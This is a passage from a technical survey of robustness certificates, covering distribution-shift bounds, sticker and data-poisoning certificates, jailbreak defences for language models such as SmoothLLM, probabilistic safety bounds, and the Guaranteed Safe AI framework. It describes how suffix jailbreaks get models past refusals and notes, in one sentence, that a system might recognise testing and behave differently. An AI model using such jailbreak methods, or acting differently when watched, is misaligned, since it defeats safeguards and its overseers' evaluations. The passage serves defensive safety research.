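Total variation and Hellinger distance both reach their maximum if a new camera makes every image slightly brighter than any image in the old population. The Wasserstein distance handles this case better because it measures the smallest average distance that inputs have to move, with their labels unchanged, to turn one population into the other.

Kumar, Goldstein and colleagues (2022), in *Certifying Model Accuracy under Distribution Shifts*, study a classifier that adds Gaussian noise to each input once and then answers. For every population within a Wasserstein distance ε of the old one,

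new accuracy ≥ old accuracy − ( 2Φ(ε/(2σ)) − 1 ).

For σ = 0.5, a shift of 0.1 lowers the guarantee by 8 percentage points and a shift of 0.5 lowers it by 38. The proof compares the distributions of noisy copies around an input's old and new positions. If the positions are a distance d apart, the probability of a correct answer differs between them by at most 2Φ(d/(2σ)) − 1. This bound flattens out as d grows, so its average over all inputs is at most its value at the average distance.

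The bound also covers an adversary whose alterations have an average length of at most ε. Such an adversary can leave most images unchanged and alter the vulnerable ones by more than ε. Computing the bound takes one pass per image, and Kumar and colleagues needed about 25 seconds for 100,000 samples. The bound guarantees overall accuracy but does not show which answers are stable.

Ordinary certificates can absorb a shift if they hold at a larger radius than needed. Suppose an input passes the test at radius R + s and then moves by at most s. Everything within R of its new position is still inside the certified ball. By Markov's inequality, at most a share ε/s of inputs move further than s, so

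new adversarial risk at R ≤ old certified risk at R + s + ε/s.

The CIFAR-10 network of Hu and colleagues has a certified error of 18.3% at radius 0.14 and 31.4% at radius 0.28. For a shift of ε = 0.014, the limit on its adversarial risk at radius 0.14 is therefore 31.4% + 10% = 41.4%, again ignoring sampling error. Changing every pixel value by one brightness level would be a shift about fifteen times as large.

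Another approach multiplies the size of the shift, ε, by the largest rate at which the loss can change. If the loss is L-Lipschitz, the new average loss is at most the old one plus L·ε. *Certified Learning under Distribution Shift* (2026) derives such a bound from a verifier's proven limit on a network's sensitivity. *Concave Certificates* (Chu, 2026) notes that global Lipschitz bounds are often conservative and replaces the straight line L·ε with a curve that follows how fast the loss can actually grow.

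The same bound could replace a generalisation bound if the ball around the training data were large enough to contain the population. But as Chu points out, the radius needed shrinks only like N^(−1/n) for N examples of n numbers each. For CIFAR-10, a hundred times as many images would reduce the radius by about 0.15%.

Even a tiny shift can matter when failures are rare and severe. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) proves that two populations can be arbitrarily close in both KL divergence and Wasserstein distance while their one-in-N worst cases are far apart, if N is large enough. Similarly, a shift with a total variation distance of only about one in a million can raise the probability of a disastrous error from one in a billion to one in a million, making it a thousand times as common.

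### Alterations outside the threat model

Many harmless-looking changes fall outside a certified Euclidean ball. CIFAR-10 images have a length of about 30, so dimming one by 10% moves it a distance of 3, while most certified radii are below 2. A 5-by-5-pixel sticker, which covers 2.4% of the image, moves it by 4.3 if each covered value changes by 0.5. Shifts and rotations can move an image much further. If an image has black and white stripes one pixel wide, shifting it sideways by one pixel moves it by 55.

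Smoothing can cover some of these changes if noise is added to the alteration's parameters instead of the pixels. Kumar and colleagues describe a colour shift with three numbers, one each for red, green and blue. The shift (1, −1, 0) doubles the red values, halves the green ones and leaves blue unchanged, after which the image is rescaled so that its brightest value is 1. Two colour shifts in a row have the same effect as one shift by the sum of their parameters. Adding Gaussian noise to the three parameters therefore gives the same formula as before, with ε now measuring the average colour shift.

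Preprocessing can completely remove the effect of some alterations. If the classifier receives only one randomly chosen colour channel, rescaled to a maximum of 1, colour shifts of this type do not affect it. With this method, certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 87.1% for colour shifts of any size. Rotations are harder to handle because their angles do not add up exactly on a grid of pixels. Each rotation requires estimating values between pixels, so two rotations of 10° give a slightly different image from one rotation of 20°.

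For stickers, Levine and Feizi proposed a counting argument in 2020. The network classifies an image many times, seeing only a narrow vertical band each time, and each classification counts as a vote. On a picture 32 pixels wide, a sticker 5 pixels wide touches at most 8 of the 32 possible bands of width 4. It can switch up to 8 votes from the leading class to a rival, so the answer cannot change if the lead is more than 16 votes.

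The same argument works for an adversary who tampers with the training data, which test-time certificates do not cover. The developer splits the data into separate parts, trains one classifier on each, and has the classifiers vote. Changing one training example can change only one vote, so a prediction that leads by at least 2k + 1 votes stays the same after k changes.

These methods all require a precise description of the alteration. Kumar and colleagues leave weather patterns and facial expressions to future work because predefined distance functions may not describe them well. A certificate can also guarantee the wrong behaviour when a permitted alteration changes the correct answer. For example, inserting "not" turns "the tumour is benign" into "the tumour is not benign". A text classifier certified against one inserted word for the first sentence gives both sentences the same answer,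 so it must be wrong about one of them.

### Certificates for language models

Most certificates for text cover a limited number of edits. *AdaptDel* (2025) handles insertions, deletions and substitutions by taking a vote over copies of the text with parts deleted at random. *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (2025) computes such a certificate in a single pass without randomness. Both papers concern classifiers that assign a text to one of a few classes.

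Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*, apply the idea to jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to give answers it was trained to refuse. They give many copies of a prompt to Llama-3-8B, a model with 8 billion weights, hiding a random selection of the user's tokens in each copy, and take a vote on whether to refuse. Edited tokens can affect only the copies in which at least one of them is visible. If these make up a share t of all copies, the leading answer can lose t and its rival can gain t, so the lead has to exceed 2t to guarantee that the result stays the same.

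The paper's theorem requires a lead of only 2t − 1, which does not follow from its proof. In the recommended setting, each copy keeps 70% of the tokens, so a single edited token appears in 70% of copies. The lead would have to exceed 140%, which is impossible, so the published certificates for this setting are not valid. If each copy keeps 10 of 100 tokens, a nearly unanimous vote withstands up to six edits. But with a tenth of the tokens, the model's accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam with four options per question, fell from 68% to 34%. In experiments, the defence cut the success rate of a standard attack from 84.2% to 1.2%. This is useful, but it does not guarantee protection against other attacks.

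Many jailbreaks append a string of characters, called a suffix, to a harmful request. SmoothLLM defends against them by changing random characters in the prompt and taking a vote over the model's responses. Its guarantee assumes that a suffix always stops working once k of its characters have changed. Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, tested this assumption on two models with 7 billion weights and found that the success rate fell exponentially as more characters changed but did not reach zero. In one case it was still about 4% after six changes. They replace the assumption with a weaker one, that the suffix works with probability at most ε after k changes, and estimate ε from experiments. The resulting figure is a forecast for the attacks they measured, and a new kind of attack could have a much larger ε.

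A certificate may also cover a very narrow property. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) computes guarantees for defences that randomise the prompt, by finding how an adversary could do the most damage with a limited change in probabilities. It certifies that the model does not output the word "sure", but a model can comply with a harmful request without using that word.

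*Harnessing non-adversarial robustness in large language models* certifies robustness to random changes, such as typing errors, on classification tasks where the model's first word or part of a word gives the answer. A correction raised the average guarantee under altered formatting to 37.9% for Qwen-3-8B, but the average for Llama-3.1-8B was only 8.4% even after the correction.

Longer answers are harder to certify because each token depends on all the earlier ones. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) explains that a certificate for the tenth token assumes the first nine are fixed. If an adversary can change any of those nine, the certificate no longer applies. Requiring identical text is also too strict, because equivalent answers can use different words.

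*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) instead bounds the probability that a model gives a harmful answer to a given prompt. This probability cannot be computed exactly, since a model with GPT-2's vocabulary has about 10^470 possible answers of 100 tokens. An upper limit can be calculated from sampled answers with the Clopper-Pearson formula. If none of 10,000 sampled answers is harmful, the probability is at most 0.046% with 99% confidence, which still allows 460 harmful answers in a million. The paper also steers generation towards harmful answers to obtain a lower limit above zero.

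*C-SafeGen* (2026) computes upper limits on the risk of unsafe output and steers generation with a guardrail model, a classifier that detects harmful text. If a classifier decides what counts as harmful, a bound on how often it flags text can leave out harm that it fails to recognise. *Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026) tested guardrail classifiers based on models up to the size of Llama-3.1-8B. It defined harmful regions in a model's internal representation and checked whether the classifier flagged every point in them. Every classifier provably missed some points, although these points may not correspond to any text that a user could write.

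The models with 7 or 8 billion weights in these studies are far smaller than the leading models of 2026. Each certificate also covers only a fixed label, a forbidden word, a known attack or the answers to one prompt, not harmless behaviour in general.

### What such guarantees are worth for AI safety

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers of dangerous AI systems provide quantitative safety guarantees. In its framework, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, a world model describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings, and a verifier proves that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The guarantee may be a proof for all inputs or an upper limit on the probability of a violation.

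Dalrymple and colleagues argue that tests alone are not enough, because testers can miss failures that a more capable adversary would find. In their example, an autonomous vehicle drives a million miles without a safety driver intervening, and they conclude that its failure rate is probably below one in a million miles. The exact hold-out bound is higher, at about three in a million at 95% confidence. This bound holds only while conditions stay the same, and Dalrymple and colleagues note that human drivers might become more aggressive around such vehicles.

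They think a rigorous theory of generalisation could help extend test results from a limited set of conditions to a broader one. But they point out that any method based on tests relies on strong assumptions, for example that the test inputs resemble those the system will later receive. Tests therefore can't easily rule out that a system recognises when it is being tested and behaves differently. They also expect powerful AI to create new situations, so they advise developers to assume that the population will shift.

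Schmidt Sciences' *SAFE-AI* (2024), a draft research agenda from a philanthropic funder, is more sceptical. It cites Cohen and colleagues' smoothing theorem as an example of the simple properties that researchers can guarantee, but says that complex safety properties "currently remain out of reach". It considers certified robustness promising enough to fund but excludes conventional formal verification, because it doubts that this can establish important safety properties of the largest language models. Mu and Lim object that formal verification often fails to capture the full range of real-world alterations and takes too much computation for large models. They prefer statistical tests with random alterations, but these do not show that a model can withstand an adversary who searches for the worst alteration.

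Papers from 2026 still disagree with this scepticism. *Beyond Red-Teaming* concludes from the gaps it found that developers need certifiable guardrails, and *C-SafeGen* describes defences without provable risk limits as unsuitable where safety requirements are strict. Their results are better evidence against relying on tests alone than for the claim that general guarantees are within reach.

A robustness certificate is a small example of what Dalrymple and colleagues propose. Its world model is that the input moves by at most R, its specification is that the answer stays the same, and its verifier is the certification method. It works because the world model and the specification each fit in one line. For a language model that takes actions on a user's behalf, both would have to describe people, institutions and other software, and an error in either could make a correct proof irrelevant.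 Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty and suggest using several specifications, or a probability distribution over them, and world models that overestimate the possible effects. Their approach is more plausible for a narrow system whose possible effects engineers can list, such as a machine controller, than for a general assistant.
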